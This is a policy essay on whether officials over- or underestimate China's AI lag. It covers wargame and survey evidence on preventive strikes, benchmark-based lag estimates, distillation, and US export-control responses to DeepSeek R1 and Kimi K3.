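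Axios also reports that the developers' concern about such attacks has been rising over time. The danger may be growing as real AI improves. Or recent players may have read more about AGI and already believe that the winner takes everything, in which case the game's results partly reflect news coverage.

Neither exercise was designed to test when a government would use force. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) recommended that American policymakers run an exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI programme, and the means it might use. It also called for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of advanced systems. Organisers would learn more about the need for that tracking if they gave some groups a bad estimate.

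### Confidence and fear in a nuclear crisis

The wargame that comes closest to testing this question is about cyberweapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported on a game in which 580 players led a fictional nuclear-armed state through a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own command system was vulnerable to one.

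Schneider and her colleagues found that fear of being vulnerable created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, although many strategists would expect it to, because a state that might lose its weapons has a reason to use them. The fear did encourage some teams to delegate or automate the authority to launch, which raises the risk of an accident. Teams that trusted their own cyberweapon were more dangerous, because they tended towards more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces.

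In AI terms, the frightened teams rated their rival's capabilities highly, while the confident teams thought it could not protect itself well. The result therefore supports the view that underestimating a rival is more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about a long race, because the rival's power did not grow from year to year as it does in the preventive-war models.

An earlier experiment, reported in 2006 by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, points the same way. About 200 volunteers played national leaders in a simple wargame. They were overconfident on average, and those who expected the most success were the most likely to attack. But the experiment measured the players' confidence rather than assigning it, so aggressive people may have been both more confident of winning and more inclined to attack. In that case, correcting their estimates would change little.

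Laboratory work also supports the other side. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley paid people to bargain repeatedly over a resource while their relative strength shifted. They failed to agree more often when the bargaining was more likely to continue, as the commitment problem predicts. The decline they faced was real, as in Fearon's model, but an imaginary one would probably have the same effect if they believed in it.

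### Public support for a preventive strike

Survey experiments have tested support for preventive strikes more directly, though again on nuclear programmes. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told 762 British and 1,273 American adults about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support bombing its facilities. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy. In Britain, about 34 per cent supported a strike on a non-democracy and 21 per cent supported one on a democracy. In the United States, the figures were about 53 and 42 per cent.

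A gap of 11 to 13 points is large for a change of a few words, and it fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that highly autocratic governments attract more attacks. Tomz and Weeks also varied the strength of the country's conventional forces, which mattered less. But they told all participants the country would have its first bomb within six months, so the experiment can't show how much support would fall if the bomb were five years away or the forecast came with a warning that it might be wrong.

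The respondents were ordinary citizens, not the officials who order air strikes, but that may matter less than it seems. Joshua Kertzer later compared 162 pairs of experimental results, with one result in each pair from political elites and the other from the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide.

### What officials do with an uncertain estimate

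Real estimates of a rival's AI are uncertain, and leaders can interpret the same expression of uncertainty differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official who had worked on the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Colleagues who had approved the same words gave him answers ranging from 20 to 80 per cent. A government willing to attack at any probability above 25 per cent would wait if it took the phrase to mean 20 per cent and attack if it took it to mean 80.

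Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments in which national security professionals judged proposed actions using probabilities given in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. This is the opposite of the rashness feared by many analysts, who have resisted giving numbers partly because a figure such as 60 per cent looks more scientific than it is. The findings are good news for people who write about a rival's AI, because leaders who see an explicit 30 per cent are reminded of the 70 per cent chance that the event won't happen.

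The experiments also found that when respondents had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the worst estimators. These results give some reason to think that a numerical estimate calms the official who reads it but makes the analyst who writes it too sure. Friedman and colleagues suggest that training could correct the overconfidence.

*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. The officials were heavily overconfident, much as the general public is. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, though nobody knows how long the improvement would last in a crisis.

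Overconfidence can make an analyst underestimate a rival as well as overestimate it, because an overconfident analyst who thinks a rival is weak is too sure of its weakness. The effect on the risk of attack depends on how much evidence a government wants before it acts. Suppose the evidence justifies a 70 per cent probability that the rival is close to AGI, and an overconfident analyst reports 90. A government that would attack only above 80 per cent now attacks by mistake. If the evidence justifies 30 per cent and the analyst reports 10, a government that would attack above 25 per cent now holds back. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to start a war where leaders are cautious and need a high probability before attacking.

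Friedman's officials were also too ready to judge a statement true, so it matters who frames the question. If an agency is asked for the chance that China is secretly ahead, and separately for the chance that it is behind, its answers may add up to more than 100%. This bias would lead officials to overestimate China when the question is about a threat, and to underestimate it when a president asks whether the American lead is safe.

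These results come from questions whose answers researchers could check. Friedman notes that in many real cases the line between success and failure is subjective, which makes it hard to say whether decision-makers were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Estimates of a rival's AI often have this problem. For example, whether China "reached AGI" in a given year depends on the definition of AGI.

### The experiment nobody has run

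No published study appears to have randomly assigned people an underestimate or an overestimate of a rival's AI. The closest may be a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who gave randomly chosen respondents different messages about an AI arms race with China, some stressing national advantage and others the risks of racing. Zhang and Dafoe varied the argument for or against competing, but not how strong China was supposed to be.

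An experiment to fill the gap would set the facts about a fictional rival and randomly give officials an estimate that was too low, correct or too high. The wrong estimates would misstate either the rival's current lag or how fast it was closing, and each official would play either the leader or the follower. Halfway through, a new model release would reveal the truth to half of them. All the officials would choose among the steps of the ladder, from faster development to military attack, once before the release and once after.

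To detect a change from 50 to 60 per cent in support for some step, with the usual statistical safeguards, researchers need nearly 400 people in each group they compare. RAND's series, with about 13 players a session, had filled about 700 seats in total. If players decide as a committee, as they do in Two Moonshots, each session produces only one decision, so six sessions would give six observations. A survey of individual officials would be easier to run at that size, and Friedman has already recruited nearly 1,900 of them for one.

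## How far AI estimates have been wrong, and in which direction

Nobody knows exactly how strong China's AI is, but anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish, and several groups did so in 2026. Comparing their results with what officials, journalists and the companies themselves claimed is the best way to find out whether people are overestimating or underestimating China's AI.

### Turning scores into months

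Testers score models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and convert the gap in scores into months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking lags. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score, so it depends on a forecast. Analysts can therefore give different figures without disagreeing. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that its backward-looking lag was about five months. The forward-looking estimate was that Chinese models would need about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced in April.

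The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), combines benchmarks with a method from school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving any given task. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's model scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

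The measured gap between two models depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, but on CAISI's hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32. Percentage gaps in the news are therefore hard to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index had already found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top models. A gap of 3 per cent can represent many months of progress if the tests are too easy to separate the best models.

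A lag also grows every day until the follower releases something better. In a table from Epoch AI, an American research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 when it came out in July 2025. The American models closest to that score dated from March and April, so China trailed by three to four months. Three prominent Chinese models released between September and December scored about the same or slightly less, and by then the lag was close to eight months. Epoch puts the average lag from 2023 to the end of 2025 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

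### The 2026 figures

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model appeared to match American models that were only two months old. According to The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek acknowledged on release that it was three to six months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves the most weight because the agency chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so developers could hardly have trained on them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects the agency of a political agenda, but choosing the tests in advance limits how much such an agenda could influence the result.

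The Decoder also notes that the American lead is widening on CAISI's chart but has stayed roughly steady on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Scaling01 found an even larger difference when he measured Kimi K3 on two indexes in the same week. On the Artificial Analysis index, the model trailed by less than two months, and the trend had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On Epoch's index, it trailed by about five months and the trend lines never crossed. He prefers Epoch's index because Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding tasks and tests of AI agents, skills that Moonshot's own list of benchmarks also emphasised.

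NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested models on cyber tasks and found that the best Chinese open-weight models matched American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. This is the clearest measurement of a shrinking lag, but it covers only cyber tasks.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
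|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023–25 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, any country | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| NDTV, on the UK institute | Chinese open-weight and American models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
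| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 and American models | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch's index | Kimi K3 and American models | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |

Even the conversion from points to months is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, which corresponds to eight points on its index. Elsewhere it calculates that the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The two figures probably differ because models arrive in jumps, which a trend line smooths out.

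These measurements also go out of date quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. The September ranking is consistent with Scaling01's suspicion in July that American companies were holding back stronger models. An official who read in July that China had nearly caught up and spent the summer drafting a policy on that basis would have finished it after the claim had stopped being true.

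By late November, reports pointed the other way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described forecasts that China's lag could grow from between three and six months to as many as nine, because of export controls, weaker Chinese chips and an American crackdown on copying. The best American model then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47. These figures are weak evidence of a dramatic change since the summer, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime and the nine months was a projection. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

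### The case that Americans overestimate China

In June 2023, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans overestimated Chinese language models. Chinese researchers they had spoken to thought these models were at least two or three years behind. Judging by Epoch's later figures, the article overstated the gap, since the longest lag Epoch has measured from 2023 onwards is 14 months. But it was right that China was not about to take the lead. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index through 2025 was American.

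By 2026 most exaggerated estimates were off by months. In April *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, stated that the American lead had shrunk from over a year to two or three months, while CAISI measured it at eight. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report suggested a lag of about two months, but DeepSeek itself acknowledged three to six.

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they say China will win the AI race if American companies slow down. The strongest evidence for this view is the gap in computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that leading American developers have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese chips are improving, but Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't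 About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* finds that Huawei's network for linking them has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk concludes that American companies could slow down somewhat and probably keep their lead.

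The missile gap is a better comparison for forecasts about Chinese AI than for descriptions of it today. American analysts in 1960 believed in missiles that the Soviet Union had not built, whereas Chinese models exist and American companies run them every day. The similarity is in predicting, from a real but limited achievement, that the rival will soon be ahead.

### The case that they underestimate it

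People who think Americans underestimate China argue first that Chinese companies and the Chinese army may have models that no outsider has tested. This is a sound argument about military systems, but most of the hidden capability in commercial models is probably American. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it, whereas there is evidence that Chinese companies rush to release their models. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of the American lead.

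DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 a month later were all stronger than most Americans had expected. Good forecasters should be surprised in both directions, but these surprises mostly went one way, which suggests that expectations before each release were too low. Expectations after each release were often too high. When R1 appeared, many people decided that China had caught up, but almost two years later 80,000 Hours still put Chinese models about six months behind.

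The most serious argument is that the measured lag is real but doesn't offer much safety. The House Committee on Homeland Security, working with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned in a report of 20 November 2026 that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Its example is an open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

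A five-month lag is unsurprising because it falls within the UK institute's range for cyber tasks, and the lag is more than six months if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff had Mythos. The committee's point is stronger if it rests on what the model can do rather than on the lag. If a hospital needs a year to replace software that such a model can break into, it is exposed whether the lead is five months or eight. CNAS's *Red Lines*, a review of systems from seven Chinese developers, likewise recommends judging them by what they can do and "not just how far behind they are". A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* agrees that even a steady gap of six to nine months becomes worrying once models pass certain levels of capability.

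The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. Scaling01 reports that the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader that stays eight months ahead can always handle tasks four times as long as the follower can. If the leader now handles 16-hour tasks and the follower four-hour tasks, in eight months they will handle 64-hour and 16-hour tasks, and the leader's advantage will have grown from 12 hours to 48. The follower will still reach each dangerous threshold eight months after the leader. Officials who care about those thresholds and officials who care about superiority can therefore interpret the same lag in opposite ways.

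### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Whether China can ever pass the United States in AI depends partly on how far it has kept up through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. American models acquire many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and developers reward success. This is expensive, and a follower can save much of the cost by training on the finished answers. One small DeepSeek model went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In that case, DeepSeek was copying its own model. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

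Nobody disputes that Chinese companies distil American models, but people disagree about how many months this is worth to China. Beijing says the technique is standard and the accusations of theft are unfounded. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines also reportedly used output from an earlier model in China's Kimi series in its own early training data.

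The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the most explicit estimate. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates from the past relationship between computing power and capability that the American advantage of 16 to one in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts the lead by about six and a half months, which leaves roughly the lag that Epoch observes. The AI policy researcher Saif Khan similarly thinks that without distillation the lag could almost double from its present three to six months. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

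The House committee came to a similar view without giving a number. It found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. Airbnb and DoorDash were among the companies that supplied documents. They know how well Chinese models work but have little way of knowing how the models were trained. The committee relied on federal investigations and American developers for information about training, and part of its evidence is classified.

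Several people who work on language models think that such claims exaggerate the effect:

- A researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point. The large gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows, which Chinese companies have to do themselves.
- Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. Copying can bring a big improvement in a skill that a company has no training method for, but most distillation is routine work on data.
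- A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which appeared in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found the practice widespread in industry but noted that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent start-ups distil because they lack data, whereas large technology companies have plenty and, at the time of writing, had not been caught distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign involving 151 million exchanges, so that distinction no longer looks reliable.

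Followers can also learn without using a rival's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* lists gossip, researchers who change jobs, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk calls all these advantages "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, and suspects that they add up to more than IFP's six and a half months. But Chinese researchers have also made real advances in efficiency, and more than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin. IFP's figure also depends on a small number of distillation experiments, so it could easily be wrong by several months.

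A better test may now be under way. Anthropic says that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Over the next year, the lag should lengthen, perhaps towards 13 months, if copying matters as much as IFP thinks, and stay near seven if Chinese progress is mostly homegrown. The result will be hard to interpret, because resellers still offer access to Claude, and a model's code and actions remain visible even when the company hides its reasoning. Washington also announced further restrictions on chips on 16 November, so a longer lag in 2027 could be due to either the safeguards or the chip restrictions.

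### How Chinese leaders rate American AI

No official Chinese estimate of the lag, comparable to CAISI's, appears to be public, but some heads of Chinese companies have been frank about it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that in July 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, its founder Liang Wenfeng warned that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate and not just imitate. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media, which paraphrased his reasoning, he thought copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance surpass it.

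These men think the Americans are ahead, and measurements support this, but they may still underestimate the lead. Like Epoch, Chinese researchers can date only the American models they know about. If the strongest models stay inside American laboratories for two months, a Chinese estimate of the lead based on public releases is two months too low. DeepSeek's published comparison had a larger error in the same direction. It put the company two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found eight.

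Chinese officials seem to take American systems seriously. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find and "weaponize" software flaws. Reuters found documents in which Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, which strongly suggests that it thinks the American models are better. The officers and engineers CSET studied overrated American military AI in the years to 2020. No comparable study exists for 2026, and the public statements show no sign of panic about an American breakthrough.

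Beijing may still misjudge how much frontier AI matters. According to Minval's summary of the Foreign Policy article that revives the missile-gap comparison, China measures success by how widely its economy uses AI. Its August 2025 plan aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear how officials will measure adoption. If AI systems soon take over AI research, as Delaney thinks possible, a government focused on adoption will have underestimated the American programme's importance, even if it knew every benchmark score.

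### Level, trend and importance

In 2023 informed observers were more likely to underestimate Chinese AI than to overestimate it, and by more than a year. Since 2025 they have tended to underestimate it before a major release and overestimate it for a while afterwards. In 2026 the most common public error was to overestimate it by two to six months, based on benchmarks that companies had selected or on small percentage gaps. The main exception is cyber capability, where the shrinking lag reported by the UK institute and Zhipu's model both suggest that an official who applied the seven-month average would underestimate China.

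Forecasts of the trend have erred more clearly towards overestimation. People have repeatedly predicted that China would soon take the lead, often by extrapolating from its latest models, and so far it has not. On Epoch's index, the lag has risen and fallen since 2023 with no lasting progress towards zero. Distillation is one reason to expect this, because a developer that learns from a leader's output gains less as it catches up. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because it covers only three years and American restrictions changed throughout. Someone who now assumes that the restrictions will stretch the lag to a year or more could easily underestimate China instead.

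The importance of a rival's AI is the hardest thing to estimate, because no benchmark measures it. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", but if the race has no end point, he has overestimated how much a Chinese lead in models would matter. Washington has probably underestimated how much China gains from models that are good and cheap but not the best. A seven-month investigation by the House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already common across the American economy, and that much of their use is hard to trace. The Cipher Brief says that armies need years to absorb new AI, so a few months' lead in the laboratory gives a state little advantage on the battlefield. An intelligence agency could therefore estimate the lag correctly to the week and still leave a president with the wrong idea of what a rival can do with its AI.

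## How governments have responded to surprises and to fear of losing

People who worry most about underestimating a rival expect a government to panic when it discovers its mistake. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, allow a rough test of this. Both Chinese models were stronger than most people in Washington had expected, and much of the American response is public. Washington has also restricted China's access to chips in years when no release surprised it, so its reactions to surprise can be compared with its responses to a steadier fear of losing.

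### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

When American officials first restricted chip exports in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China, as Chow reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 nearly matched the leading American models and had reportedly cost far less to train.

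Investors took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most advanced models, lost 17 per cent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion. Shareholders feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips, a concern that had little to do with China's power as a state. American stocks soon recovered and technology companies kept building data centres, as Towfighi and Isidore recall in *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026).

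Trump reacted more calmly than the market, calling R1 a "wake-up call" but saying that cheaper methods could help American companies too. Within days, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules.

Several measures from those weeks look like reactions to R1 but came first:

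- In December 2024 the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips, chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, described the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.
- In mid-January 2025 the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
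- On 16 January, four days before R1, it published stricter checks for the factories that make and package chips (BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025)).

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build American data centres, the day after R1's release, but a project that size must have been planned earlier.

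The measures that R1 clearly prompted were small. Taiwan, Australia and Texas, among others, barred DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. R1 probably strengthened the case for this, but Biden's officials had already considered it, and by April the two countries were in a tariff war. In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, which officials linked to a deal over rare earths, the Chinese minerals used in magnets and electronics. Six months after R1, American controls on chips for China were therefore roughly where they had been when it was released.

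The measure aimed most directly at DeepSeek had not taken effect by June 2026. In 2025 a committee of several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist whose members need hard-to-get licences to buy American technology. A senior State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services. But the administration held off listing the companies because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

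No military response to R1 is on record. The closest thing to a possible covert response is a cyberattack. On 27 January 2025 DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media later reported that the attacking computers had American addresses. The addresses are poor evidence of who was responsible, because anyone can rent or hijack a computer in the United States. A suddenly famous service also attracts criminals. Nobody has publicly shown that a government was involved.

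### Kimi K3, July 2026

By the summer of 2026 most people in Washington measured the American lead in months. Chow wrote on 22 July that it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" in a few days, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba surprised many there. One index put K3's lag at five to seven weeks, but another put it at about five months. If the second is closer to the truth, some officials went from underestimating Chinese AI to overestimating it within a week. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US-China competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

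Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July and claimed that it came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within two days. It planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July. Until then, nobody could fully check many of Moonshot's claims, as Hamit notes in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026). American officials made their main accusations before that date.

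On Friday 17 July Taiwan's main stock index fell by more than 6 per cent and the Japanese market by 4 per cent. In New York the Nasdaq closed down 1.4 per cent and Nvidia more than 2 per cent, according to CNN Newsource's *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026). Investors had other reasons to sell. Oil prices were rising after American attacks on Iran overnight, Alphabet had reportedly delayed an important model, and chip shares had been falling since late June. Even if K3 caused the whole fall, Nvidia lost far less than it had after R1. Investors may have been less surprised the second time, though two episodes can't show a pattern.

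Officials reacted more sharply to Kimi K3 than they had to R1. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration was examining whether Chinese models relied on stolen American intellectual property. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of using banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that stole American intellectual property. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026) reports that Moonshot denied distilling American models and that most analysts doubted the charge, partly because Fable had been available only briefly before K3 appeared.

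If Kratsios was right, the surprise was no reason to think much more highly of Chinese engineers, and the remedy was to enforce the rules better. Analysts cited by Semafor instead thought K3 exposed the limits of American chip controls. Semafor's technology editor, in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, argued that a government "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen its own defences. By the end of July, Silicon Valley was debating whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models, as Feng reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026). K3 gave new arguments to people who wanted tighter controls, looser controls or better cyber defence, but it did not settle which policy was right.

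The largest measure of the next four months was a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. K3 may have contributed, since Kratsios had alleged that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, one of five countries for which the rule adds licence requirements. But most of the groundwork came before K3. In May a memo had reaffirmed the ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to Chinese firms, and officials had spent months examining whether those firms obtained them through foreign subsidiaries, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The Commerce Department's export bureau had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

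A scandal probably influenced its timing more. Earlier in November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. Officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of smuggling chips to China, and US officials also suspected her of spying for China. Huang soon returned to his job, but Beijing had expected tougher controls as soon as he left. The department then put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. No sanctions on Moonshot appear to have followed by the end of November.

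| Measure | Date | Link to the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter rules on chips and memory | December 2024 | Before R1 |
| AI Diffusion Rule; checks on chip factories | January 2025 | Days before R1 |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | From January 2025 | Prompted by R1 |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April to July 2025 | Considered before R1, which probably helped |
| Approval to blacklist DeepSeek and others | 2025 | R1 probably helped; the White House held back |
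| Accusations against Moonshot and threat of sanctions | July 2026 | Prompted by K3 |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Part of summit talks that began before K3 |
| Limits on remote use of chips | November 2026 | Under way before K3, which may have helped |

American officials do not seem to have panicked in either case, if panic means a hurried decision they would have rejected a month earlier. The closest thing to panic was the speed of the accusations against Moonshot, but a threat of sanctions is easy to drop.

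### Chip controls without a surprise

The United States took its most important measure against Chinese AI before any Chinese model had alarmed American officials, who believed that their country was years ahead and wanted to keep it there. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a few generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first broad export controls followed on 7 October, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

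The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, said it updated the controls in October 2023 to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage" (BIS). By December 2024, the stated concern was advanced AI itself.

A government can adopt chip controls without overestimating its rival. It may think, correctly, that the rival is well behind, depends on foreign chips and would gain a lot from having more of them. It does have to believe that AI will matter a great deal. Fear of a fast-rising rival strengthens the case for controls, but so does confidence that they will work. Chip controls are therefore weak evidence that Washington has overestimated China, though they show how far a state may go when it thinks a technology is decisive.

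Officials also haven't tightened controls every time Chinese AI improved. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022. After R1, the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule under pressure from industry and allies. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. It tightened the rules again in November 2026, after the Nvidia scandal and criticism from Congress.

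The November rule closed a gap that had been open for years. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought for use at home. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or some 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 2,048 similar chips.

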